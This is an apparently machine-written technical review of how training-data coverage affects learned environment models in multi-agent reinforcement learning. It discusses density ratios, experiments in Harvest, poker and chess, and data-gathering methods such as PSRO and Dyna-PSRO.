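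This is a particular problem in games, because players often avoid situations where they would affect one another. If driver B always yields at the one-lane bridge, the recordings are consistent with a model in which the two cars move independently and would pass through each other. Disproving a local rule requires cases where its supposed inputs were the same but the outcomes differed systematically with something else, such as the other car's position. Data in which the other car never gets close cannot contain such cases.

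### Linear features and low rank

In the linear games that Nika and colleagues study, the data have to cover directions of feature space instead of individual state-action pairs. Suppose that the number of apples that regrow is a linear function of the number of apples nearby and the number of pickers:

regrowth = θ₀ + θ₁ × apples + θ₂ × pickers

Three noiseless observations can determine the three coefficients, and therefore the regrowth for any number of apples and pickers. But if the data always has exactly four apples per picker, no number of observations can separate the effect of apples from the effect of pickers. This matters when the target strategy sends many pickers to a nearly bare patch, where there are far fewer than four apples per picker.

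Nika and colleagues measure uniform coverage by a number κ, which describes how much the data vary in the least-covered direction. Under this condition, their error bound is inversely proportional to κ. With d features, κ can be at most 1/d, so adding features makes the assumption more flexible but weakens the guarantee. When the data contain people's preferences between episodes instead of rewards, the learner has to estimate rewards from comparisons, so *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* also requires the differences between the compared episodes' features to vary in every direction.

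A planner needs more than linear rewards, and in linear games the transition probabilities are linear too. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, explains that features spanning the whole space are enough for ordinary supervised learning if the true function is in the model class, but that reinforcement learning needs a different coverage condition. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) cites a related result for a single agent, that partial coverage is enough for learning with an environment model if the model class contains the true environment.

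A linear rule with d features can fit any d linearly independent observations perfectly, so only further observations can test it. In the orchard, errors that grow when there are many apples and many pickers together would suggest that the rule is wrong, because it has no term for their combined effect. Even if the rule fit crowded patches well, that would be weak evidence that it fits nearly bare ones.

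Unlike linear games, low-rank completion does not require anybody to know the features in advance. It assumes that a table, such as one with a row for each of the first player's strategies and a column for each of the second's, has a low rank r, meaning that it is the sum of r simpler tables in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. A 100-by-100 table of rank 2 has 396 free parameters, so a few hundred well-placed entries can in principle determine all 10,000. They cannot recover an empty row, which represents a strategy that nobody has played. In the matrix game, the table has rank 1 whatever the missing payoff is, so low-rank completion cannot predict that payoff, whereas the additive rule predicts −1.

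One can test the assumption by hiding some recorded entries and predicting them from the rest. But the players' choices determine which entries are recorded. If they avoid certain combinations because the results are bad, the hidden entries will not resemble the missing ones, and the test will be too easy.

The environment's structure also affects how good coverage can be. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) observes that assuming some dataset covers every strategy with a low density ratio may itself restrict the environment's dynamics. For example, if 1,000 strategies each lead with certainty to a different state at the same step, any data distribution gives at least one of those states a probability of 0.001 or less, so the density ratio for the strategy that reaches it is at least 1,000. The ratio can be low for every strategy only if different strategies lead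 to largely the same states.

### Do learned models recombine what they have seen?

Nam and colleagues used single-agent tasks to test Smith and Wellman's idea. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Expert recordings of this task contain many positions and directions of movement, but an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. They trained models on such recordings and tested them on tasks such as Avoid-T, where the agent must avoid the block. They checked that each position and each action in the new tasks fell within the range of the training data, though many combinations of position and action were rare or absent.

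Some of the models received the true positions of the objects, so errors in interpreting images could not affect them. With these models, planning worked as well as before or better in new tasks that involved only free movement, but it got worse in every task that required contact with objects. Prediction errors in the contact tasks often rose 10- to 1,000-fold. This fits the theory, since the effect of a movement in open space depends on little else, while the effect of a push depends on the exact positions of both objects. Models that worked from images generally did even worse.

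The researchers also found that recombination can fail in states where the expert had nearly always taken the same action. When they kept the state fixed and changed the action given to the model, its predictions changed less in these states than in others. A model can predict the recorded outcomes there well while ignoring the action it is given. It has then learned what usually happens next under the expert's strategy.

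The experiments do not show how well models handle new combinations of agents. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features, such as a familiar object in a new position, from new combinations of objects. It notes that researchers have done relatively little to test object-based environment models on new combinations of objects. This kind of test is closer to predicting a game with a new group of players.

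Low prediction error is also a poor guide to whether a model has generalised well enough for planning. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, trained several models on expert recordings of Push-T and used them to plan routes to a goal. When the starting points and goals came from expert play, LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts and DINO-WM in 92%. When they came from random play, the success rates fell to 50.8% and 20%. Changing the background colour as well reduced LeWM's rate to 6%.

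Maes and colleagues then compared prediction errors on successful and failed attempts, using 256 attempts at each of four levels of difference from the training data. Average error rose with the difference, but at every level the errors for successes and failures largely overlapped. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because a planner needs to find only one sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and in open space many do. They found that prediction error was more closely related to planning success in contact tasks, where fewer sequences work. Searching for an equilibrium probably tolerates less prediction error than finding a route, because the planner has to compare the payoffs of many deviations.

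### A multi-agent test with changed layouts

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) studied three cooperative tasks: opening two doors in order, reaching goals without colliding, and passing each other in a narrow corridor. The training data came from expert players whose share of random actions ranged from almost none to almost all. Some models used an automatically discovered causal graph to weight their inputs, while one had no such graph.

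More randomness in the data made the models more accurate when the players switched to an adversarial strategy. In the collision-avoidance task, the error fell by up to a factor of 100. Models with more accurate graphs also predicted better, but this was because randomness improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh compared models trained with the same share of random actions, the relationship disappeared, and the model without a graph did as well as the main model with one. Most of this improvement therefore comes from better coverage rather than from the causal structure.

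Ghosh then changed the environment instead of the strategies, testing the trained models on seven altered layouts without retraining them. For each model, Ghosh divided the error on the new layout by the error on the original one. On the three layouts that rearranged space, the median ratio was 1.9 for models trained with 1% random actions and 5.3 for those trained with 99%. Ghosh concludes that random play improves coverage only within the original layout. However, a lower error on the original layout also raises the ratio, so these figures do not show that random data increased the models' error on the new layouts.

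Changing only the transition rule left the ratio at about 1. Ghosh takes this as evidence that the large errors came from unfamiliar positions rather than fragile predictions of movement. But the model could not have learned a rule that changed after its training, so the ratio probably stayed near 1 because the players rarely encountered the changed transitions. In another altered layout, a closed door confined an agent to a small area, and the best model's error fell to 16% of its original level. A new environment can therefore be easier to predict than the old one if it keeps the players in familiar situations.

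The causal graph helped when the models had less information. On a stretched version of the two-door layout where players could see only part of the room, the main model with a graph had 0.53 times the error of the model without one. When Ghosh corrupted the graphs, the median error rose in all six groups of environments, by factors of 1.16 to 17.9, and the models did worse than with no graph. A corrupted graph could make a model ignore a relevant input, which did the most damage to models trained on the most random data.

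## What do experiments with different training strategies show?

Random play gives every action some chance of appearing in the data, while recordings of skilled players mostly cover the situations those players reach. Researchers have compared models trained on these two kinds of data in Harvest, in small poker games and in chess. Which kind works better depends on the play used in the test, the size of the game and what counts as an error.

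### Seven models of one orchard

In *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2024) trained seven models of Harvest on different combinations of three policies. One policy acts at random. The other two, called A and B here, came from separate runs of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that builds a set of strategies by repeatedly training a best response to the ones it already has.

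Each dataset contained one million transitions, divided equally among the possible pairings of its policies. A and B form three pairings (A with A, A with B, and B with B), so each pairing supplied about 333,000 transitions. Adding the random policy makes six pairings, which halves the data on play between trained policies to 500,000 transitions. Any benefit from random play therefore arises despite having less data on skilled play, and cannot be due to a larger dataset.

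The test used 16 profiles, covering every way to assign four policies to the two seats. The fourth was another PSRO policy that was not used to train any of the models. The table gives each model's average loss over these profiles. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, so lower is better and a confident mistake produces a large loss.

| Policies in the training data | Observation loss | Reward loss |
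|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| A | 5.33 | 1.55 |
| B | 4.25 | 1.52 |
| A and B | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Random and A | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| Random and B | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| Random, A and B | 1.45 | 1.62 |

Adding random play cut the observation loss by more than half in all three comparisons. Combining the two trained policies, A and B, helped much less. The loss was 5.33 or 4.25 with one policy and 3.76 with both. Random play alone did about as well as A and B together, but every mixture of random and skilled play did far better than either kind alone.

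The choice of test profiles favours this result. The random policy takes part in 7 of the 16 profiles, and the models trained only on A and B had no data on such play. Their training data included 4 of the 16 profiles, compared with 9 for the model trained on all three policies. Accuracy in predicting a player who wanders at random matters less to someone looking for an equilibrium between skilled players. The average is a fair measure of a model's accuracy across many kinds of play, but it is less informative about accuracy under one particular target.

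Observation accuracy and loss rank two of the models in opposite order. The model trained on A and B had the highest observation accuracy, 0.83. Including random play lowered the accuracy to 0.68, although it also lowered the loss from 3.76 to 1.45. Smith and Wellman attribute this to the imbalance between common and rare outcomes in the data, and to the many irrelevant observations that a player with no purpose produces.

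One model can have both higher accuracy and higher loss than another because accuracy measures only how often the model's top choice is right. Suppose one model is right 83% of the time and gives the truth a probability of 99% when it is right, but one in a billion when it is wrong. Its average loss is about 3.5. A second model is right only 68% of the time, but gives the truth a probability of 70% when it is right and 5% when it is wrong, so its average loss is about 1.2. The first model gives almost no probability to outcomes that happen 17% of the time, which is dangerous for a planner that relies on its probabilities. A planner that uses only the top prediction would do better with the first model. Smith and Wellman's models are deterministic and return one prediction per step, so for their planner the drop in accuracy may matter more than the improvement in loss.

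### Accuracy is misleading when most steps earn nothing

The accuracy ranking is even stranger for rewards. The model trained only on random play had a reward accuracy of 0.73, while the one trained on A and B had 0.50. Smith and Wellman found that the first model always predicted the most common outcome, no reward, so its score reflects how often nobody earned a reward in the test rather than what the model had learned.

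For example, if a player picks an apple on 10 steps out of 100, a model that never predicts a reward is 90% accurate. A model that correctly predicts 4 of the 10 rewards, but also predicts 20 that do not happen, is only 74% accurate. A planner would learn nothing about where to find apples from the first model and at least something from the second.

Recall, the share of actual rewards that a model predicts, is 0 for the first model in this example and 0.4 for the second. In Harvest, the model trained on A and B had a reward recall of only 0.26, which rose to 0.37 when the data included random play. Smith and Wellman explain that A and B compete fiercely and over-harvest, which leaves few apples to pick. A random player does not compete, so a trained policy paired with one picks more apples and produces more examples of rewards. When random players are paired only with each other, there is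 no skilled picker to provide these examples.

But the evidence that random play helps with predicting rewards is weak. The uncertainty ranges for the lower and higher recall overlap (0.19 to 0.33 and 0.26 to 0.48). Recall is also easy to inflate, because a model that predicts a reward at every step has a recall of 1. The reward loss got slightly worse, rising from 1.16 to 1.62, though Smith and Wellman report no measurable effect on it. The evidence is clearer that random play alone is bad for predicting rewards, since its loss of 3.27 was about twice that of any other dataset.

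### From better predictions to better play

Smith and Wellman's planning experiments tested whether better predictions lead to better strategies. The learner played against the policy that none of the models had seen in training. Training first on model-generated episodes raised the learner's return from 23.0 to 31.2. With a model that had predicted poorly, the return was 26.1. This is within the uncertainty range for the learner without a model, 19 to 27, so the poor model may not have helped.

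The learner could also use the model while choosing its actions, by comparing the predicted next states for three candidate actions at each step. The table combines these results with the earlier ones. "Warm-up" means training on model-generated episodes before any real play, and "mixing" means continuing to include some of these episodes once real play begins.

| How the learner used the model | Return, better model | Return, poor model |
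|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Warm-up | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| Choosing actions | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Choosing actions and mixing | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Choosing actions and warm-up | 44.1 | 21.0 |
| Choosing actions, warm-up and mixing | 44.3 | 33.1 |

Smith and Wellman conclude that planning is unlikely to do harm when applied effectively. Without the warm-up, however, the learner did far worse with either model than with no model. Their explanation is that the learner has to estimate the value of predicted states, which may look unlike any real state, and that the warm-up teaches it to do this early.

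Model quality had a large effect once the learner had warmed up, with the same method achieving returns of 44.1 with one model and 21.0 with the other. This supports using better training data in general, but it does not show which property of the data was responsible, because the experiment compared only two models, which differed in both their observation and reward predictions.

The distance between the true payoff tables and those estimated by rollout was generally more than 100. If the tables held one payoff for each player in each of the 16 profiles, a distance of 100 would mean a typical error of about 18 (100/√32) in each payoff, which is most of what the learner earned without planning. Errors this large would make it impossible to tell most good strategies from bad ones.

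### Random and expert poker games

Li and colleagues varied the training data for the harder task of finding an equilibrium from a fixed dataset. They used Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (a slightly larger game with two rounds of betting), Liar's Dice and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. For each game, they generated one dataset from random play, one from expert play and one from strategies that were still being learned. They also mixed the random and expert data in different proportions.

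The proposed method, which solves the game defined by a learned model, worked well on random data and slightly worse on expert data. Behaviour cloning, the baseline, worked well on expert data but got steadily worse as the share of random data increased. More data improved the solutions based on the model, but made cloning more consistent without improving it much. In Kuhn poker, two quite different algorithms for solving the learned game gave almost the same results, so the quality of the model probably mattered more than the choice of solver.

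Random data suited the model because random play often reaches every possible game of Kuhn poker. There are six ways to deal the cards and five possible betting sequences, which makes 30 complete games. If both players choose each action with equal probability, the rarest of these games occurs once in every 48 on average, so 1,000 random games would contain about 21 examples of it. In the equilibrium where the first player never opens with a bet, only 10 of the 30 games ever occur. A model trained on that equilibrium would have to predict the other 20 without data, and Li and colleagues' solver treats the model's predictions as the rules of the game. Random data can mislead some models that have to infer a hidden card from a bet, but theirs does not have to, because it takes the game state as an input.

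Cloning benefits from expert data because a good copy of an equilibrium is close to an equilibrium in the situations the data cover, while even a perfect copy of a random player still plays randomly. This closeness may not hold elsewhere in the game, as in Freihaut and colleagues' contested state, which an equilibrium never reaches.

Li and colleagues also combined the two strategies, varying the weight on cloning from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best weight rose with the share of expert data. They report that the combination beat both of its parts in all cases, but the procedure partly guarantees this. Weights of 0 and 1 reproduce the two original strategies, and Li and colleagues chose the best weight by measuring regret in the real game, so the combination could not do worse than either part in that test. Choosing the weight this way also requires access to the real game, which somebody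 with only a fixed dataset would not have.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried two methods designed for a single agent learning from recorded data. Neither came close to an equilibrium, whatever the mixture of random and expert play. They suggest this is because these methods optimise each player's strategy separately, without allowing for the other players' responses.

Random play cannot cover larger games as easily. If a situation arises only after a particular sequence of choices, each of which a random player makes half the time, it appears about once in 1,000 games when the sequence has 10 choices and about once in a billion when it has 30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their games are small and leave full-scale poker to future work. In Nguyen and Wellman's bargaining game, data from play near equilibrium gave better results than data from random play.

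### Learning chess from lists of moves

Research on board games provides separate evidence about random and expert data. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained language models on lists of chess moves, without any picture of the board. To continue a game legally, a model must track the position in some way, and researchers call whatever it has learned about positions and rules an implicit environment model.

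The models of Harvest and poker take the players' actions as inputs and predict the results, while a chess language model predicts the actions themselves. Its predictions therefore depend on both the rules of chess and the habits of the players in its training data.

In earlier work, random games seemed to be better training data. Balogh and Jelasity cite two papers which found that models trained on random games learned the rules better than models trained on selected games. These are *Emergent World Representations*, a study of Othello by Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), and *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024).

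Vafa and colleagues also argued that a high rate of correct predictions is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. In Connect Four, for example, players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. A model that ignored the game and picked columns at random would make no illegal moves until a column filled up. Testing it on whole games, especially unusual ones, would show that it had not learned the rules, even if counting its legal moves in ordinary games might not.

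Balogh and Jelasity tested models over whole games against an opponent playing White. The opponent makes only legal moves, and the model replies with the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The model fails if it replies illegally or predicts that the game has ended when it has not. A model is sound if no legal sequence of moves can make it fail. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, using six datasets and four training methods, and none was sound. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and chose the move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. It succeeded in 97% of games against an ordinary model trained on ten million random games.

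Yet training on random data worked less well than training on human games. Against an opponent who moved at random, the same model trained on random data failed in 67% of games, while one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in 11%. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a second type of language model, LLaMA, the figures were 70% and 23%. On unseen games of the kind each had trained on, the two original models had made legal moves almost equally often (99.86% and 99.85%).

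### Why the human games looked so much better

The amount of data explains little of this gap. More random games lowered the failure rate against a random opponent from 95% after 500,000 games to 85% after two million and 67% after ten million. But human games are shorter, so the Lichess dataset contains only 17% more moves than the largest random one. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a model on eight million games in which the chess program Stockfish played White. That dataset has a third fewer moves than the random one, and the model failed in only 15% of games.

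The length of the test games matters more. Games against the model trained on Lichess data lasted about 50 moves on average, counting both players' moves, while games against the one trained on random data lasted about 107, which gave the second model about twice as many chances to make a mistake. A model that imitates competent players can presumably checkmate a random opponent quickly, whereas one that imitates random players would do so only by chance.

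The table separates illegal moves from other failures. To adjust for the number of moves, the last column divides the share of games that ended with an illegal move by the average number of moves the model made per game.

| Training games | Moves in the data | Games failed | Games ended by an illegal move | Illegal moves per 1,000 model moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 48 million | 95% | 61% | 15.4 |
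| 500,000 high-quality human | 37 million | 82% | 72% | 22.1 |
| 10 million random | 969 million | 67% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 642 million | 15% | 12% | 4.7 |
| 16 million human | 1,138 million | 11% | 5% | 1.9 |

By this measure, the model trained on ten million random games and the one trained on 16 million human games made illegal moves at almost the same rate. The two smallest datasets contain the same number of games, and the model trained on the random one made illegal moves less often.

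The model trained on ten million random games failed mostly in other ways. It wrongly predicted the end of the game in 16% of cases, compared with 2% for the model trained on 16 million human games. Another 42% of its games failed without falling into either category. Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly became unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. This may account for many of those failures. The weakness has more to do with the length of the training games than with whether the players chose their moves at random.

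The starting positions also favoured each model's own kind of play, because every test began with ten moves from the model's training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started the Lichess model from random legal moves instead, its failure rate against a random opponent rose from 11% to 24% after 20 such moves, 36% after 40 and 50% after 60. Against the opponent that looked for illegal replies, it rose from about 39% to 86% after 60. A fair comparison would also start the model trained on random games from human openings.

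Changing who plays White can even reverse the ranking. In one test, each model continued the game by choosing the moves for both sides. The model trained on ten million random games failed in 26% of games, and the Lichess model failed in 43%. With training sets of 500,000 games, the model trained on random games failed in 62% of games, and the model trained on human games failed in 76%.

Some of the Lichess model's failures seem to reflect human behaviour rather than the rules of chess. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns after a serious mistake. When White played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, with illegal moves corrected, the model failed in 29% of games, mostly by wrongly predicting the end of the game. Resignation cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained on Stockfish games showed the same pattern,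 and those games always continue to a proper end.

### Bad moves and illegal moves

Games between competent players contain few bad moves and no illegal ones, so a model trained to predict the next move has little basis for telling the two apart. This hardly affects the soundness test, because the model needs to find only one legal move at a time and the strongest move is usually easy to identify. But it is a serious defect in an environment model, because a planner needs information about which moves are possible, and what they lead to, before it can reject the bad ones.

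Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. A model trained on human games gives a probability of at least 1% to eight of them and to no illegal moves. A model trained on random games gives at least 1% to 29 of the legal moves and to one illegal move. If each model picks from the list of moves it gives at least 1%, the first will pass a test of soundness in this position, while the second will fail if it picks the illegal move. But suppose agreement is the number of moves on both the model's list and the list of legal moves, divided by the number on at least one of them. Then the first model scores 8/30, or 27%, and the second scores 29/31, or 94%.

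Balogh and Jelasity also used this second measure. They found that models trained on random games matched the true set of legal moves more closely, as in the earlier work on Othello. The chess and Othello results therefore seem to conflict partly because they come from different measures. Training on human games teaches a model to find a legal move in familiar positions, but it teaches less about the full range of legal moves than training on random games does.

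The same effect appears when the models choose their moves differently during the test. When they sampled from their four most likely continuations at each step instead of always taking the top one, the Lichess model's failure rate against a random opponent more than doubled, from 11% to 25%. The failure rate of the model trained on ten million random games rose only from 67% to 70%.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried giving the models the missing information. Instead of training the model to predict only the player's move, they trained it to give equal probability to every square holding a movable piece, and then to every square that the chosen piece could reach. This improved the models' agreement with the rules but removed the Lichess model's advantage over a random opponent. The Lichess model now failed in 91% of games, compared with 87% for the model trained on ten million random games.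 These rates were high because training no longer favored strong moves, not because the models had become worse at chess rules. Games lasted about 131 moves, and about three quarters of them failed without an illegal move or a false ending. The Lichess model made about 2.3 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, and the other model made about 0.9.

Training a model to track the position did not help much. Balogh and Jelasity added a second training task, reporting the piece on every square. For the model trained on ten million random games, this raised the accuracy of the reported pieces from 88% to nearly 100%, but the failure rate against a random opponent rose from 67% to 70%. Their analysis suggests that the two tasks relied on largely separate parts of the model's internal representation. Testing whether a model contains the right information about the position may therefore overstate the quality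 of the moves it will predict.

### Choosing between broad data and data near the target

Broad data are better when the model has to predict the results of actions that good players avoid and the game is small enough for random play to reach the situations that matter. Kuhn poker meets both conditions when a solver uses the model's predictions as the rules of the game. Data near the target are better for copying a good strategy or predicting play between known players. They become more valuable in long games, where random players almost never reach the relevant situations. In chess, the human games had their clearest advantage when the test required only one plausible move from a familiar position.

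A mixture can protect against a poor choice. If a share q of the data comes from random play and the rest from skilled play, the density ratio for any target strategy is at most

the smaller of C_random / q and C_skilled / (1 − q)

where C_random and C_skilled are the ratios that the target would have if all the data came from one source. With 10% random play, for example, a target that matches the skilled players exactly has a ratio of at most 1.11 instead of 1. A target that relies on an action the skilled players never take would have an infinite ratio under skilled data alone. If random play reaches everything the target reaches at least a thousandth as often, the mixture brings that ratio down to at most 10,000.

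This is consistent with the results in Harvest, where all the mixtures had lower observation losses than any unmixed dataset of the same size. But a ratio of 10,000 still means very few examples of what the target does. The best share of random play also depends on how far the target is from skilled play. A small amount of play by strategies designed to find promising deviations may be more useful than a large amount of random play.

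## How can data be gathered when the target strategy is not known in advance?

Researchers who use an environment model to find an equilibrium cannot match the training data to that equilibrium in advance, because they need the model to find it. Most methods therefore alternate between gathering data with the best strategies found so far and using that data to find better ones. Others gather data that would suit any target strategy, which usually requires more samples.

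### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a popular way of alternating in games. PSRO doesn't need an environment model. It replaces a game that has too many strategies to list with a small table of payoffs between known policies, where a policy is one complete way of playing. It works as follows:

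1. Give each player one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in the table.
3. Solve the table, for example by finding its Nash equilibrium. The solution gives the probability with which each player uses each of its policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against co-players who draw their policies from the solution. The new policy approximates a best response.
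5. Add the new policies to the table, play the missing combinations, and return to step 3. The search can stop when no new policy gains anything against the solution.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the steps. If both players start with only rock, the solution is rock against rock. The best response to rock is paper, so each player adds paper, and the solution of the larger table is paper against paper. The best response to paper is scissors, so each player adds scissors. The solution is now to play each move a third of the time, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

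In this game PSRO had to list every strategy before it found the equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues say this is the worst case and cite evidence that equilibria of many longer games use only a small part of the strategy space. The table can also become too large, because it has Kⁿ cells when each of n players has K policies. With five players and ten policies each, it has 100,000 cells.

Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium play may do badly in situations that no equilibrium reaches. As a compromise, they give every known policy a minimum probability in the solution. If the minimum is 0.01 and there are two players, every pairing of known policies is played at least once in 10,000 episodes on average. The minimum was meant to produce policies that work in more contexts, but it would also help a model trained on this play, because the density ratio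 for any pairing could not exceed 10,000.

### Dyna-PSRO

PSRO plays out many strategies during its search and normally uses the resulting episodes only to train policies and estimate payoffs. Smith and Wellman's Dyna-PSRO also uses the episodes to train an environment model. It is named after Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1990 design for an agent that plans, acts and learns at the same time.

The model's data buffer stores the real episodes used to fill in the payoff table, train new policies, and test the policies during training. PSRO would generate these episodes anyway, so the model needs no extra real play. The buffer discards data at random to make room. If each new item replaces a random old one, about 37% of the old contents remain after a full buffer's worth of new data. The model therefore learns from a mixture of recent and earlier strategies.

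The first round uses no planning because the model is still untrained. The search then pauses while the model receives one million updates. From the second round on, each new policy uses the model in all three ways that Smith and Wellman tested in Harvest: for a warm-up, here of 10,000 updates; for mixing, where the model supplies a quarter of each training batch; and for choosing actions. Meanwhile, the model keeps training on the new data. Because it takes every player's actions as inputs, what it has learned remains useful when the solution changes.

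### Does the data approach the equilibrium?

Smith and Wellman argue that this process leads to the right training distribution. Their Claim 1 is that, in a game with a unique Nash equilibrium σ*, Dyna-PSRO eventually produces data with the reach probabilities of σ* if every response is an exact best response and the payoff table contains no errors. The proof uses McMahan and colleagues' result that the double oracle algorithm, a forerunner of PSRO, reaches an equilibrium if it continues until it has listed the full strategy space. Data from the current solution therefore ends up with the equilibrium's distribution.

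The claim doesn't establish how good the data are before the process ends. In rock-paper-scissors, which satisfies all of the claim's assumptions, the first two solutions produce only rock against rock and paper against paper, respectively. The total variation distance from equilibrium play is 8/9 for both, and it drops to zero only with the last solution. Smith and Wellman describe the strategies as progressively approaching the target, which is a reasonable expectation in many games, but the proof doesn't establish it.

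Smith and Wellman acknowledge that exact responses and an error-free table are strong assumptions. They cite proofs that PSRO with an imperfect table still finds an approximate equilibrium, and conclude that the data it gathers approximately match the target's. But two strategies can have almost the same payoff and lead to completely different situations. Suppose a picker earns 1 in the north orchard and 0.99 in the south, whatever anyone else does. Going north is the only equilibrium, but always going south has a regret of only 0.01 and produces no data about the north.

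The claim also excludes games with several equilibria. In Bach or Stravinsky, the data would approach whichever equilibrium the solver happened to return.

Even data from perfect equilibrium play can omit the deviations that unilateral coverage requires. But the proof of Claim 1 considers only play by the current solution, and Dyna-PSRO's buffer also contains episodes from training new policies. Each new policy trains against co-players who follow the current solution, so these episodes are unilateral deviations from it.

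In rock-paper-scissors, the solutions themselves have produced only two of the nine joint actions before the third solution. A learner that tries all three actions against rock and later against paper, in each seat, produces eight. The payoff table supplies the last one, scissors against scissors.

If the search reaches the equilibrium and trains one more response for each player, this training supplies the deviations that Cui and Du's condition requires, though only some of them in a long game. A learner soon gives up actions that seem bad. Smith and Wellman's training objective includes a small bonus for randomness, but that bonus is unlikely to produce a deviation that requires many unusual moves in a row.

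### Results on three games

Smith and Wellman compared Dyna-PSRO with PSRO on Running With Scissors and two versions of Harvest, one that describes each grid cell by its contents and one that gives the players images. In Running With Scissors, players collect rocks, papers and scissors, and when one tags the other they play rock-paper-scissors with what they have collected. The table shows average regret over five runs. One experience is a sequence of 20 steps in the real game.

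| Game | Dyna-PSRO | PSRO after similar experience | PSRO, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, grid contents | 0 after 3.2 million experiences | Not reported | 5.45 at best within 20 million |
| Harvest, images | 0.89 after 5.1 million | 6.42 | 2.50 at the end |
| Running With Scissors | 0.0020 after 10.6 million | 0.0067 after 9.6 million | 0.0035 at the end |

The first result is the most striking because 3.2 million experiences are enough to train only about three policies on real play alone, at about 1.28 million each (10,000 updates on 128 experiences each). The advantage is less certain in the image version, where the uncertainty ranges for Dyna-PSRO's result (0.15 to 1.63) and PSRO's final result (0.26 to 4.74) overlap.

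Smith and Wellman estimated regret by pooling the policies that both methods discovered in a run and measuring how much a player could gain by switching to one of them. This estimate does not count a better policy that neither method discovered, so a regret of zero here does not mean that Dyna-PSRO found an equilibrium. They warn that the approximation may mislead when comparing methods.

The experiment shows that planning with the learned model helped, but it doesn't show that PSRO's play was the best data for training the model. Testing that would require comparing the model with a second one, trained on different data and used for planning in the same way. The lower count of real experiences also doesn't include the computation used for planning. Smith and Wellman report that querying their model takes a lot of computation because it predicts full observations.

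### One dataset for every player

PSRO trains each player's response separately, so each round requires more training as the number of players grows. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) point out that Dyna-PSRO still trains responses separately and that its benefits depend heavily on the quality of its model. Their alternative, Joint Experience Best Response, collects one set of episodes in which all players follow the current solution, then uses that set to compute a new response for each player.

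This is the dataset that Claim 1 describes. As expected, Bighashdel and colleagues say that it may not cover the state-action pairs that matter for a best response. They propose three remedies. The conservative one lets a new policy depart from the current solution only where the data contain enough examples. The exploratory one perturbs the players' strategies during data collection. The hybrid one periodically returns to training each response separately in the real game.

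In Leduc poker, regret was measured after 100 rounds of each method. Ordinary PSRO was accurate but used the most episodes. A version with targeted exploration gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of episodes used, and the hybrids came close to PSRO's accuracy with far fewer episodes.

A little exploration can be very effective in a short game. Suppose that two players have four actions each and neither randomises at equilibrium, but that during data collection each player follows the equilibrium 90% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. Each of the six unilateral deviations then appears in about 2.3% of episodes, which gives a density ratio of about 43. Both players deviate in fewer than 1% of episodes. Like fully random play, this approach is much less effective in long games.

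Bighashdel and colleagues describe a model for each player, which averages over the co-players' actions. This average is harmless as long as the players see the full state, because the co-players follow the same strategies in the data and in the best-response problem, unlike in the one-lane bridge example, where such an average misled the planner. But the average is out of date as soon as the solution changes, so every round needs new data.

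### Mixing exploratory data with current play

When a planner helps choose the data, the model's mistakes affect which of them get corrected. If the model wrongly predicts that a distant grove is full of apples, the planner sends a picker there, and data from the real game correct the mistake. If it wrongly predicts that the grove is empty, the planner sends nobody and collects no data that would correct it.

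*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) presents a simple method for a single agent that addresses both kinds of error. In each round, half of the new transitions come from the agent's current strategy and half from a fixed exploratory distribution, such as an expert's play. The method then fits a new model to all the data gathered so far and uses that model to plan a new strategy.

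They compare this with fitting a model once, to exploratory data only. Write c_learned for the density ratio of the strategy that the planner produces and c_good for that of some good strategy, both relative to the exploratory data. If planning is exact, the learned strategy can do worse than the good one by at most a constant times

(c_learned + c_good) / 2 × model error with one fixed dataset

c_good × average model error with the iterative method

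The first ratio disappears because half of the new data comes from the learned strategy itself. If c_learned is 1,000 and c_good is 10, the factor falls from 505 to 10. The two errors are averages over different data, so the actual improvement may be smaller or larger. The second bound applies to the best strategy from all the rounds, or to one chosen at random from them, but not necessarily to the last one.

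No method can eliminate the factor c_good, because none can be sure of matching a strategy that reaches unexplored states. The method also needs a model that fits all the collected data reasonably well. Ross and Bagnell note that if no such model exists, the poor fit will at least show up in the training error, whereas a model fitted only once can have a low training error and still produce a bad strategy.

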